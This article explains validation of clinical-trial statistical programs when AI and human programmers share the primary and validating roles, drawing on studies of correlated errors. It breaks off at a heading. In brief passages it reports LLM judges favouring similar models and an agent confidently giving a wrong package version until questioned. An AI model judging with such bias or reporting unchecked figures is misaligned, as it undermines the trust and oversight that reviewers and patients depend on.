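# Pairing AI and human programmers as primary and validating analysts in regulated statistics

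## The two programmers and what they compare

A company that wants approval for a new drug has to show a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), what happened in its clinical trials. The evidence includes datasets and a long series of tables, figures and listings (TFLs) that report the results. Statistical programmers write the code that produces them, mostly in SAS and R. An error in the code can change a count of side effects or the estimated benefit of the drug, and it is often impossible to spot from the finished table. Many companies therefore assign two programmers to the same analysis. The primary programmer (or production programmer, in industry terms) writes the program whose results go into the submission. The validating programmer (or QC programmer, for quality control) checks those results, usually by writing a second program. The procedure is called double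 programming when both write their programs separately from the same written specification and then compare their outputs.

AI systems now write such programs too, and an AI could fill either role. Which role suits it better depends on which errors go undetected in each arrangement. That depends on what the two programs have in common and what the comparison covers.

### From a dosing record to a table

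In a submission, even the date on which a participant first received treatment is calculated rather than simply recorded.

The trial's statisticians first finalize the statistical analysis plan (SAP), before they know the results. It sets out the analyses, such as a table of the adverse events (medical problems, whether or not the drug caused them) that began during treatment. A program needs a treatment start date to make that table, but the SAP seldom includes a rule for finding one. The specification provides such rules for each variable or table.

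A programmer takes the dosing record from the trial site and converts it, with everything else the sites collected, into SDTM, the standard format for a trial's collected data. *Does SDTM Validation Really Require Double Programming?* (Gupta and Sabat Stofsel, 2025) lists the tasks involved, which include applying standard names, units and vocabulary and rewriting dates in one international text format. The doses go into an SDTM dataset called EX, for exposure. Another program reads EX and builds ADSL, a dataset with one row per participant. ADSL is in ADaM, the standard format for analysis-ready datasets that programmers derive from SDTM. Both formats come from the standards body CDISC.

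The ADSL column TRTSDT holds the date of first treatment. The ADaM implementation guide, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Rule AD1002*, defines it as the date of a subject's first exposure to treatment in the study. This leaves open, for example, whether a visit counts if the site recorded a dose of zero, and how to set the date if the site recorded the month but not the day.

The open-source project pharmaverse, which maintains R packages for clinical reporting, publishes an example program that finds each participant's first treatment date. The program converts the text of each start date into a date and time, filling in a missing time of day with the earliest possible value but leaving incomplete dates as they are. It ignores records with an incomplete date, and those with a dose of zero unless the treatment's name contains "placebo". It then sorts the rest by date and sequence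 number and takes each participant's first record. On public data from a CDISC pilot study of the drug xanomeline, this gives participant 01-701-1111 a first treatment on 7 September 2012. A matching rule for the last dose gives 16 September, so the treatment lasted ten days. The first treatment date is blank for participant 01-701-1057, who failed screening.

The placebo exception matters because, where placebo is recorded as a dose of zero, a program that kept only doses above zero would leave every participant on placebo without a treatment date.

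The date then passes from ADSL into other datasets. Pharmaverse joins it to each participant's adverse-event records to build ADAE, the analysis dataset of adverse events. JMP's *Determining If an Event Is a Treatment Emergent Adverse Event*, a help page for clinical-review software, defines an event as on treatment if it begins on or after the first dose and no later than the last dosing date plus a fixed offset. If ADSL lacks the date, the software uses the demographics dataset and then the exposure records, so even a standard tool can draw the same date from three places. The table in the submission counts the participants with on-treatment events in each arm of the trial.

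The regulator sees the data and derivation rules as well as the table. FDA's *Pilot OCE/OOD Standard Safety Data Requests v1.3*, a template for cancer trials, marks the date of first exposure in the first treatment period as required. A data definition file gives the derivation rules, and a reviewer's guide covers whatever needs more explanation. The R Consortium's *Analysis Data Reviewer’s Guide* is an example from a pilot submission in R.

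### Comparing the two outputs

Both programmers start from the same specification, SAP and source data, and each writes a program that produces the whole dataset. A comparison routine then lines up the two outputs by a key, here the participant's identifier. It lists participants and columns that appear in only one of the datasets. When a participant and column appear in both, it compares the two values, usually with a small tolerance for rounding, and reports any difference as a mismatch. For tables, programmers usually compare the underlying numbers with the routine and check the layout by eye.

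Suppose a participant on the active drug has a zero dose recorded on 3 March, because the doctor withheld the drug, and a first real dose on 10 March. The primary program lacks the dose condition, so it returns 3 March as the start date, while the validating program returns 10 March. The comparison shows a mismatch in the start date and another in the length of treatment, which is seven days too long in the primary output. If the participant had a headache on 5 March, there is a third mismatch in ADAE, because only the primary program counts the headache as on treatment.

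The comparison does not show which program is right, so the programmers have to go back to the specification. According to Gupta and Sabat Stofsel, they generally find that one of them forgot a condition or a detail. Differences can also have other causes. The American Statistical Association's *Good Analytical Practice* (2016) points out that complex derivations can follow different routes to different results, that statistical software offers many options, and that turning a written plan into code takes some interpretation. If the specification in the example states the dose condition, the primary programmer corrects the program. If it says only "date of first exposure", neither programmer has broken a rule, and a statistician has to decide what counts as first treatment in the trial and amend the specification. Both programmers then run their programs again, repeating the process until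 no differences remain.

Randall and Coar (2020), in *Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing*, describe a tracker that lists, for every output, the source data, both programs, both programmers, the dates, the validation outcome and how the team resolves any issue. The validating programmer records an issue and sends it back to the programming team or its lead. Randall and Coar urge teams to keep the whole history of issues, since a note saying only that a program passed doesn't show where errors arise.

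A clean comparison means that two programs agree, but they would also agree if they shared an error, such as a missing dose condition. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the second programmer knew nothing of the first one's work. In blind validation, the validating programmer has seen neither the primary program nor its output. Ordinary practice falls short of that, according to *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a paper by Finnemeyer and Phares from a working group of PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical-trial data. The validating programmer typically checks against the primary results and, more rarely, reads the primary code. At worst, the validating programmer works backwards to match the primary programmer's numbers.

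### Reprogramming and review

A validator can also review the primary program without writing a second one, looking for faults in the code, its output, and the log of notes and warnings from its run. CHIBE's *Collaborative Code Review* (2026), a guide from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends going through the code line by line over several sessions, with the reviewer questioning the programmer in person. The guide states that this process does not include independent verification or replication of results.

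Reprogramming and review put different demands on the validator. In the zero-dose example, a reviewer has to notice that a condition is missing from the code, which is easy to miss. Comparing outputs with a second program reveals the omission without anyone looking for it, provided that the second programmer remembered the condition. However, a reviewer may spot a line that gives correct values on today's data but will fail on next month's, an error that comparing today's outputs would not detect.

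No regulator prescribes double programming, yet the industry prefers it for analysis programs. Finnemeyer and Phares give several reasons. Programmers consider it a better method than code review. Each analysis program belongs to one study and keeps changing as the study's data come in, so companies have not considered formal software testing worth the effort. Matching output from two programs is also easy evidence that a result is traceable and reproducible.

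### How deep the checking goes

Double programming costs roughly two programmers for one result, so some companies vary the depth of checking with the risk. The PHUSE group recommends rating each dataset and each TFL on two scales, the likelihood of a programming error and the severity of its consequences. Finnemeyer and Phares give these examples:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets: likelihood | Physical examinations (SDTM), adverse events (ADaM) | Electrocardiograms, vital signs (ADaM) | ADSL, time-to-event data |
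| Datasets: severity | Medical history (SDTM) | Electrocardiograms, vital signs (ADaM) | ADSL |
| TFLs: likelihood | Safety listings, tables of adverse events or other medication | Tables of values beyond a threshold, summaries of statistical models | Efficacy figures, tables of shifts across thresholds |
| TFLs: severity | Outputs with a limited role in regulatory decisions | Safety outputs | Efficacy outputs |

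Outputs that rate high on both scales should get full double programming, and the rest progressively less. ADSL is the clearest case for full double programming because its derivations are complex and every safety and efficacy result draws on it. The adverse-event dataset rates low on likelihood because it has few derivations of its own, but it takes its treatment dates from ADSL, so any error in those dates carries over.

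Practice does not yet follow the grid. In the group's internal survey, programmers at drug companies and contract research organisations still consistently used full double programming for all datasets in CDISC formats. Methods varied only for TFLs, from independent review to as many as three separate programs. Finnemeyer and Phares do not say how many people answered, so the finding is better evidence that the custom is widespread than of its exact extent. The project's problem statement, PHUSE's *QC Workflow Optimisation*, states that the process has not changed in decades. PHUSE plans a white paper on the subject for early 2027.

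The habit arguably wastes effort. Randall and Coar argue from experience that the first hours of checking raise quality a great deal and later hours very little, and they have seen teams spend days verifying variables that no report used. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel go further and say companies could automate up to 80% of SDTM datasets with minimal validation. They offer no data for that figure, and Sabat Stofsel co-founded a company that sells an AI alternative to double programming.

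Academic trial units have fewer staff and have had to ration validation for longer. In 2014 an inspector from the MHRA, the UK's drug regulator, told the country's registered units what inspections had found. A summary from the research funder NIHR lists concerns including poorly documented validation of tables, figures and listings, and outputs that nobody could link to a program. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming for clinical trials* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) later surveyed the units, and 31 of 48 replied. Of these, 24 used independent programming, 10 used code review, and two had another statistician rerun the existing code. Most of the 24 concentrated on the trial's primary outcome. Only three had made the choice within a formal risk assessment.

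The scheme that Gamble and colleagues built from this, in workshops that included an MHRA inspector, sorts programs by purpose:

- Programs that randomise participants always need validation, though testing the output against the specification may be enough when they use standard commands.
- Exploratory programs, which a statistician writes to get to know the data, need none.
- Programs that search the data for inconsistencies need a test on deliberately altered data, to see whether they raise the right queries.
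- Derived datasets need independent programming where the derivation is complex. For simple ones, a check of the output against the raw data together with a code review will do.
- Monitoring reports need independent programming for the variables that drive decisions, such as safety and dose escalation, and no validation for simple recruitment counts.
- Interim and final analyses need it for the primary outcome, for safety and for the more complex secondary outcomes.

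The two schemes can rate the same variable differently. A trial unit might reasonably call the date of first treatment a simple derivation and require only a review, but under the PHUSE grid the date gets a full second program because it is in ADSL. The PHUSE rating seems safer, because many results depend on the date and its derivation involves many small decisions that are easy to miss.

### Four ways to fill the two roles

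A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text. Since program code is text, it can write SAS or R from a specification. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, run its program, read the error messages and try again, over many steps. A model without tools has only the material it is given, but an agent with access to the study folder can also find and read the primary program, and if it does, its validation is no longer blind.

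Companies are already trying AI on both sides of the pair. Busa (2026), in *AI Pulse*, reports a live poll at a PHUSE conference where about 48 people answered each question. Forty-five per cent said their organisation was piloting AI and 22% said it had AI in production. Asked where they applied or explored it, 28 people chose SDTM and ADaM datasets, 26 chose TFLs and 23 chose data review or quality control. Nobody rejected AI in regulated work outright, but 46% made their trust conditional on strong human oversight and another 42% on validation. The respondents skewed towards large drug companies, and several may have worked for the same employer.

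The familiar pairing of two humans is the baseline for the other three pairings. If an AI is the primary programmer and a human validates, the AI's values go into the submission unless the human's work contradicts them. A human who validates by reprogramming everything still does one programmer's full job. Only reviewing the AI's work takes far less time, which makes it tempting in this pairing, but it doesn't produce a second set of values.

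When a human is the primary programmer and an AI is the validator, no value the AI computed reaches the regulator. The AI still has an indirect influence, because its results are compared with the human's. If the results differ, people go back to the specification, which wastes their time if the human's result was right. If the results match, the output is cleared for release, so the danger is that the AI's result matches a wrong one.

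In the fourth pairing, AI systems write both programs and a human resolves the mismatches. Matching results pass without human review unless someone also samples them.

To rank these arrangements, we would need to know how many errors each lets through. The direct test is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the check finds. Most published trials instead measure how often an AI's output agrees with a reference, often a human's finished work. High agreement is good evidence that the AI can program, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the human would have noticed the other's mistake.

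## Which errors a pair of programmers can catch

Two programmers' outputs can match because both made the same error. How well the pair catches errors therefore depends on how often they make the same error together, which can't be determined from each programmer's accuracy alone. If validation is blind, the same errors go undetected whether the AI or the human is the primary programmer.

### A model of blind comparison

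Take one derived value, such as a participant's date of first treatment. Call a program wrong if its value departs from what the specification requires. The model needs four probabilities:

- *a*, that the primary program is wrong
- *b*, that the validating program is wrong
- *w*, that both are wrong
- *s*, that both give the same wrong value, which is a shared error

A shared error is one kind of double failure, so *s* is never larger than *w*, and *w* is never larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*. A blind comparison can then end in five ways:

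| Primary program | Validating program | Comparison shows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Match | 1 − *a* − *b* + *w* |
| Wrong | Right | Mismatch | *a* − *w* |
| Right | Wrong | Mismatch | *b* − *w* |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different value | Mismatch | *w* − *s* |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same value | Match | *s* |

The three mismatch rows add up to *a* + *b* − *w* − *s*. Wrong values match only in the last row, so blind comparison misses exactly *s*.

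If the two programmers swap roles, the values of *a* and *b* change places, while *w* and *s* stay the same. The probability of a mismatch and the probability that an error goes undetected do not change. Blind comparison alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either order, provided that each programmer works equally well in both roles.

When two programs are both wrong, the type of variable affects how often they produce the same wrong value. Two programs that both get a date wrong may well produce different dates, and the comparison will show the difference. A flag that marks whether a participant belongs in the safety analysis has only two possible values, so if both programs set it wrongly for the same participant, they will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

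### An invented example

Suppose a human programmer gets 20 of a trial's 1,000 derivations wrong and an AI gets 30 wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every double failure is a shared error, so *w* equals *s*. All the numbers here, including the overlaps, are invented.

| Pair | Errors of each programmer | Shared errors, which escape | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human and an AI | 20 and 30 | 3 | 44 |
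| Two humans | 20 and 20 | 4 | 32 |
| Two copies of one AI | 30 and 30 | 18 | 24 |

For the human and the AI, the mismatches come to 20 + 30 − 3 − 3 = 44.

The pair that lets the most errors through also shows the fewest mismatches. Two copies of the AI show 97.6% agreement, compared with 95.6% for the human and the AI, but they let six times as many errors through. A manager who looked only at the comparison reports would probably prefer the two copies. The AI is also a better partner for the human than a second human would be because, although it makes 50% more errors, fewer of them coincide with the first human's.

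Those results depend on the assumed overlaps. If the programmers' errors were independent, the expected number of double failures would follow from the product of their error rates: 0.6 for the human and the AI, 0.4 for the two humans and 0.9 for the two copies. All three pairs would then be excellent, with little difference between them. The example assumes overlaps five, ten and twenty times as large, respectively.

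The percentage of errors caught in the primary output depends on which programmer is primary. If the human is primary, the AI exposes 17 of the 20 errors, or 85%. If the AI is primary, the human exposes 27 of 30, or 90%. Three errors escape in both cases, so an experiment with seeded errors that reported only the percentage caught could make one order look better when the submission would be no cleaner.

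### How often human programmers fail together

Long before AI could program, engineers used N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system compares their outputs while it runs, usually by majority vote. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on large numbers of cases and treating matching outputs as correct, which is the reasoning behind double programming. In both uses, engineers assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

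John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program, which evaluated fifteen geometric conditions on radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote in Pascal and could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

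Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

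The counts for individual pairs are closer to double programming, and they vary widely. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them, although the overlap expected by chance was 0.3 inputs. Program 22 failed 9,656 times and program 6 failed 1,149 times, but they failed together on only 15 inputs, close to the 11 expected by chance. A company that assigns two programmers to a dataset cannot know in advance which kind of pair it has.

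About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Faults found in only one program tended to be slips, such as using the wrong array index, while the shared faults were misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing remove the slips but not the misconceptions. If so, trial programming should show the same pattern, because programmers debug their own work before anyone compares it. Forgetting a rule for zero doses, for example, is much like forgetting the 180-degree case.

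Two programs can also fail on the same input because of different mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused failures on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the program at once. In a trial, such an input might be a participant whose first dose was zero and whose second dose has an incomplete date. If one programmer mishandles the zero and the other mishandles the incomplete date, both start dates are wrong, but they probably differ, so the comparison shows a mismatch.

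In their 1986 study, Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which programs failed together, whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so their figures correspond to *w* rather than *s*. Comparing outputs would have missed fewer errors than they counted, but they did not report how many fewer.

A follow-up analysis, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), gives another reason not to dismiss comparison as a way for developers to test programs. Comparing versions can never reveal a fault that all of them share with identical effects, but faults with identical effects were very rare among the student programs. Much more often, two faults gave the same wrong result on some inputs but caused separate failures on others, which made them detectable by comparison.

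Suppose a specification requires programs to fill in an incomplete dosing date with the earliest possible date. The primary program instead drops every record with an incomplete date, while the validating program drops only those missing both the day and the month. If a participant's first dose date lacks both, the two programs use the second dose and agree on a wrong date. If it lacks only the day, they disagree, and anyone who investigates will reread the rule and may well find both faults. Detecting the faults this way requires a participant whose first dose date lacks only the day. Knight and Leveson used a million inputs, but a trial may have a few hundred participants, and perhaps none with such a date.

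Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They blamed the result on a casual classroom process and predicted that disciplined development would remove most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their critics had never tested for independence, and that a NASA study with 20 programs from four universities had since rejected it too. The reply is convincing on the narrow claim that failures are not independent. It does not establish how much failures would overlap among professionals, and according to Shape of Code, later studies found much lower error rates than the students had.

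Redundancy still helped in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three programs that decided by vote failed on 0.004%. A second or third program is well worth having, but it reduces failures much less than it would if the programs failed independently.

### When AI systems write both programs

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 language models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, a better record than the students had. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

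That excess looks smaller than the human one, but the faulty AI programs resembled each other much more closely. In each experiment, 21 programs failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs. The 21 human programs all failed a different number of times, so no two of them can have failed on exactly the same inputs. Among the AI programs, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and most of those pairs came from different agents. Changing the programming language also made little difference, since 81 of the 146 faulty pairs written in two different languages failed on identical inputs.

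The main cause was one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions ask, in effect, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when the smallest circle that contains them is sometimes a different one. The partial overlap that exposed human faults in Knight's analysis was thus often missing. A comparison between two programs with this mistake, and no other, would probably have shown nothing on any of the million inputs. (Like the 1986 study, the experiment recorded which inputs failed and not whether the wrong outputs were the same, but the same wrong formula should usually give the same wrong output.)

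Ron and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion because having three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, while no other failed on more than 1,000. When two of the three programs contained the common mistake, they outvoted the correct one. Double programming has no vote, so if both programs contain the common mistake, their results match and the mistake goes undetected.

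A larger study with more varied tasks, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), collected programs by twelve models for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the wording of the prompt. A company that has one AI write the primary program in SAS and the validating program in R should therefore not expect the change of language to provide much independence.

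Running the same AI twice is the weakest form of the pairing. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 software repairs, with five attempts per model at each. On almost every task, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed. GPT-5 submitted a repair every time, and on 19 of the 50 tasks all five of its repairs were wrong. The wrong repairs for a task also closely resembled each other, and Mehta takes this as a sign that the model misread the problem in the same way each time. The resemblance is weaker evidence than the pattern of failures, because Mehta compared these repairs with repairs to unrelated problems, which would have little in common anyway. The tasks were hard, and newer models would solve more of them. But the pattern of failures is what one would expect if most errors come from a fixed misreading, which a second run would not correct, rather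 than from bad luck.

None of these studies directly measures how often two wrong programs give the same wrong answer, which is the ratio *s*/*w*. Multiple-choice tests can measure this kind of agreement because they record each wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

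A more recent test supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several of the 15 models it tested got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered almost every question correctly.

The ratio could be higher or lower for code than for multiple choice. A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, which should make matching errors rarer. But a derivation often has one tempting mistake, such as leaving out the dose condition, and everyone who makes it gets the same value. The leaderboard percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio for SAS programs, though they do make it hard to believe that two models' errors are unrelated.

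Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address a problem that also affects match rates in trial programming. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Even if their errors are independent, two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. To remove this effect, Goel and colleagues build on an existing measure called error consistency:

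(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Zero means the overlap is no greater than chance, and one means it is complete. Their own version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. The simpler formula is enough for the invented example, where it gives 0.10 for the human and the AI, 0.18 for the two humans and 0.59 for the two copies of one AI. The raw agreement rates, all between 95% and 98%, barely distinguish the three pairs.

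Goel and colleagues found that this adjusted overlap rises with accuracy across 130 models, and Kim and colleagues found the same with a different measure. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. The same bias could affect an AI that reviews another AI's program instead of writing its own.

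Better models do not necessarily make the pairing more dangerous, though, because two programmers cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If the AI in the invented example improved from 30 errors to 5, two copies could share at most 5, about as many as the two humans share. But if they shared all 5, the second copy would catch nothing, and the company would in effect be relying on one unvalidated program. To justify that arrangement, the company would need other evidence that the AI is accurate, since a clean comparison between the copies would provide none.

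On this evidence, two copies of one model are a poor substitute for double programming. They will catch occasional slips, and their mismatches are worth investigating, but a match between them is weak evidence that they avoided the misreadings that matter most. Models from different companies are a better choice, though still far from independent. In either case, someone needs to check a sample of the matching results, because the remaining errors are among them.

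### A human and an AI

The most important number for this subject is how often a human and an AI make the same errors, and nobody appears to have published it for trial programming. The overlap between two human programmers' errors also seems to be unmeasured, despite decades of double programming. Existing tests with AI report match rates instead. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, warn that two instances of one model will tend to make the same errors, but they give no count.

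The closest direct comparison of human and AI errors outside trial programming concerns puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted the errors that people and language models made on grid puzzles into seven categories and found broadly similar profiles. This is suggestive, but two programmers can be equally prone to forgetting conditions and still forget different ones. Whether comparing their outputs reveals an error depends on whether both fail on the same item with the same result.

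The two missile-defence experiments offer a hint about code, since people and AI agents worked from the same specification. Both groups had trouble with geometry, especially comparing angles at limited precision. Four students used cosines, and some agents measured the angle from the other side. Both methods are correct in exact arithmetic but fail in borderline cases when precision is limited. So humans and AI can fail on the same problem by making different mistakes. Ron and colleagues do not report a count of joint failures, which could be obtained by running the surviving student programs and the new AI programs on the same inputs.

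A human and an AI should share fewer errors than two copies of an AI would, because the human knows the particular trial, has habits learned from a particular employer, and gets tired or distracted for reasons unrelated to the model's training. They will probably still share well more than chance would produce, because language models learned to program from code that people wrote, presumably including their customary shortcuts, and both programmers read the same specification with the same difficult passages. The invented figure of 3 shared errors fits these expectations, but so do 1 and 10, and at 10 the human and the AI would be a clearly worse pair than the two humans.

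A study could narrow the range, but it would need derivations whose correct values came from neither programmer, and it would have to count shared errors, not just matches. With the usual formula for comparing two proportions, at 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing 18 escaped errors per 1,000 from 4 would take roughly 900 derivations per pairing, and distinguishing 4 from 3 would take about 55,000. A few companies working together could find out whether an AI pairing is much worse than two humans, but they would struggle to show that it is slightly better.

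### Errors outside the comparison

No pairing protects against an error in the specification. If the SAP counts adverse events up to 30 days after the last dose but the specification mistakenly says 3 days, two careful programmers will both use 3 days, whether they are people or AI systems, and their outputs will match. Neither program is wrong under the model's definition, so the error doesn't appear in *a*, *b*, *w* or *s*. A programmer may notice the discrepancy and ask about it, but checking the specification against the SAP is a separate task that somebody has to carry out. Ambiguous wording is less dangerous because it produces a mismatch whenever the two programmers read it differently, but the error goes undetected if both choose the same wrong reading. Ambiguity is also hard to eliminate. Knight and Leveson used a specification that had already been used in an earlier experiment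 and believed that it caused none of the common faults, yet Ron and colleagues traced some of their agents' failures to its unclear wording about angles.

### When the order starts to matter

The two roles are interchangeable only if each programmer writes a complete program without seeing the other's work and the results are then compared. In the worst case, a validator who sees the primary output adjusts the second program until it matches, and all of the primary programmer's errors go undetected. In the invented example, that means 20 errors if the human is the primary programmer and 30 if the AI is.

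When the validating analyst reviews the primary program instead of reprogramming it, there is no second value to compare, so the errors that escape are those the reviewer overlooks. How many escape can depend on whether the person or the AI is the primary programmer, because their programs contain different numbers of errors and there is no reason why human and AI reviewers should overlook the same proportion.

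Even after a blind comparison, the way a team settles mismatches can also make it matter whether the AI or the human was the primary programmer. If the person who settles them tends to trust the primary output, or the human's, some wrong values will remain, and their number will depend on who had which role.

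## An AI writes the primary analysis and a human validates it

In the drug companies' published accounts of this approach, a person always works with the AI as primary programmer. That person gives the AI instructions, corrects the program it writes and is responsible for the result, which a second person validates. The approach therefore still takes two people, and it saves time only if the first person works faster with the AI than without it.

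### From specification to program

*Utilizing AI for Automated Conversion of ADaM™ Specifications to R Code*, by Ehmann and Offenbecker, describes the steps at the drug company GSK but doesn't name the model. The AI receives the specification as four text files, which list the variables, permitted codes, fixed values and derivation methods. A standard prompt explains how the files relate to each other. For example, when a variable is marked as derived, the AI has to look up its method in the methods file. The method for age might be to count the years from birth to first treatment, which only works if the program has already derived the date of first treatment.

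The prompt also covers what trial programmers know from experience, such as ADSL's structure of one row per participant and the columns that link it to other datasets. Ehmann and Offenbecker advise programmers to write for an AI that has never built an ADaM dataset. For instance, the specification should replace "baseline" with an exact rule, such as the last non-missing value before day 1.

The AI returns an R program that reads the data, derives the variables and saves the dataset. The primary programmer runs it, fixes whatever fails, and then checks block by block that each variable comes out as expected. If a rule is unclear, the programmer can amend the specification and have the AI rewrite that part. A check of the whole dataset follows, including record counts and the spread of the derived values.

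The validating programmer then starts from the specification and may not reuse the AI's draft, the primary programmer's code or the exchange with the AI. This rule doesn't cover the primary output, so the validation is not necessarily blind. It also allows the validating programmer to generate code with the same AI. If that happens, both programs start from AI drafts and can share errors, as Ron and colleagues found among coding agents. To get the protection of a human validator, the company must require the validating programmer to write the second program themselves.

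Some workflows add an approval step before any code exists. Liu and Ci (2026), in *AI-Powered Multiple-Agent Pipeline for Automating ADaM Dataset Generation*, describe a system from their company, Yesod AI, in which an AI looks for gaps in the specification and suggests better wording for a programmer to accept or reject. In their example, the original rule for the time of first treatment is a garbled sentence about the first exposure record. The AI's version takes the earliest start date in a participant's exposure records and leaves the variable blank if there are no records.

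The new rule is clearer, but it still has no condition on the dose and no instruction for incomplete dates. With the old, garbled rule, one of the two programmers might have asked about zero doses or handled them differently from the other. With the new rule, neither has a reason to stop, so both programs will probably return 3 March for the participant in the earlier example whose first real dose came on 10 March, and the comparison will show a match.

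Once the programmer has approved the specification, the system writes code for each variable separately, runs it, and feeds any error messages back to the AI until the code runs without errors or the system reaches its limit on attempts. It then checks properties such as the number of records, the variable's type and the pattern of missing values. The wrong start date would pass these checks, since it is a valid date in the right place. Liu and Ci report that programming time fell by more than 80% in trial cases. They give no figures on accuracy and do not name the model.

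### How much the agent does alone

*Next-Gen Statistical Programming* (Rothe, Kalappurakal and Liu, 2026) describes a larger effort at Johnson & Johnson. In autumn 2025, about 90 statistical programmers, statisticians and other colleagues attended five training sessions on writing code with AI. They used Kiro CLI, a coding agent from Amazon that runs Anthropic's Claude models. In their slides, Rothe and colleagues list as one lesson that the programmer remains responsible for the quality and accuracy of the code.

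Rothe and colleagues give a small example of why. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, searched the web for an R package called ggtangle and gave its current version as 0.0.9. When the user asked whether it was certain, it changed the answer to 0.1.1, which a person confirmed. They warn that a similar error in a p-value or a survival estimate could hide a safety problem. The agent corrected itself only because the user questioned the answer, and a reader has little reason to question a plausible p-value.

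The paper matches the agent's autonomy to the risk of the task, at three levels:

- A supervised agent needs a person's approval before it acts. This level is for efficacy tables, safety summaries and other parts of a submission.
- A semi-autonomous agent works within set limits and refers exceptions to a person. The example is routine derivations in ADSL, with automatic checks.
- A fully autonomous agent works with minimal oversight on simple conversions of date formats and units.

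The middle level looks too lenient for ADSL. PHUSE's grid rates ADSL high on both scales, and ADSL supplies data for the safety tables that a person is supposed to approve. Rothe and colleagues disclose that AI wrote most of this part of their paper and that they checked it.

DPS2R, Johnson & Johnson's own tool for tables, listings and graphs, belongs to the supervised level. It starts from a mock-up of the output with programming notes, finds the ADaM variables it needs, drafts a plan and writes the R code. It stops for the programmer's approval six times: after interpreting the mock-up, comparing it with earlier ones, reviewing the metadata, choosing the variables, planning, and writing the code. OpenAI's o4-mini does the comparison with earlier mock-ups, and automatic checks confirm that the code parses and its functions exist.

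When AI drafts tables of real-world data at Pfizer, programmers must approve the code before it runs, and the system restricts the AI to functions the company has already validated. Heerah and Jeng describe this process in an abstract in PharmaSUG's *Paper Presentations* (2026), the programme of a conference for pharmaceutical programmers.

Early approvals can catch a wrong analysis population before any code depends on it. But these approvals are reviews, in which people tend to miss errors, and the primary programmer is the one who gives them. Johnson & Johnson therefore left its validation process unchanged. Once the draft works, it goes through the same risk-based validation as any other program.

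### How accurate the drafts are

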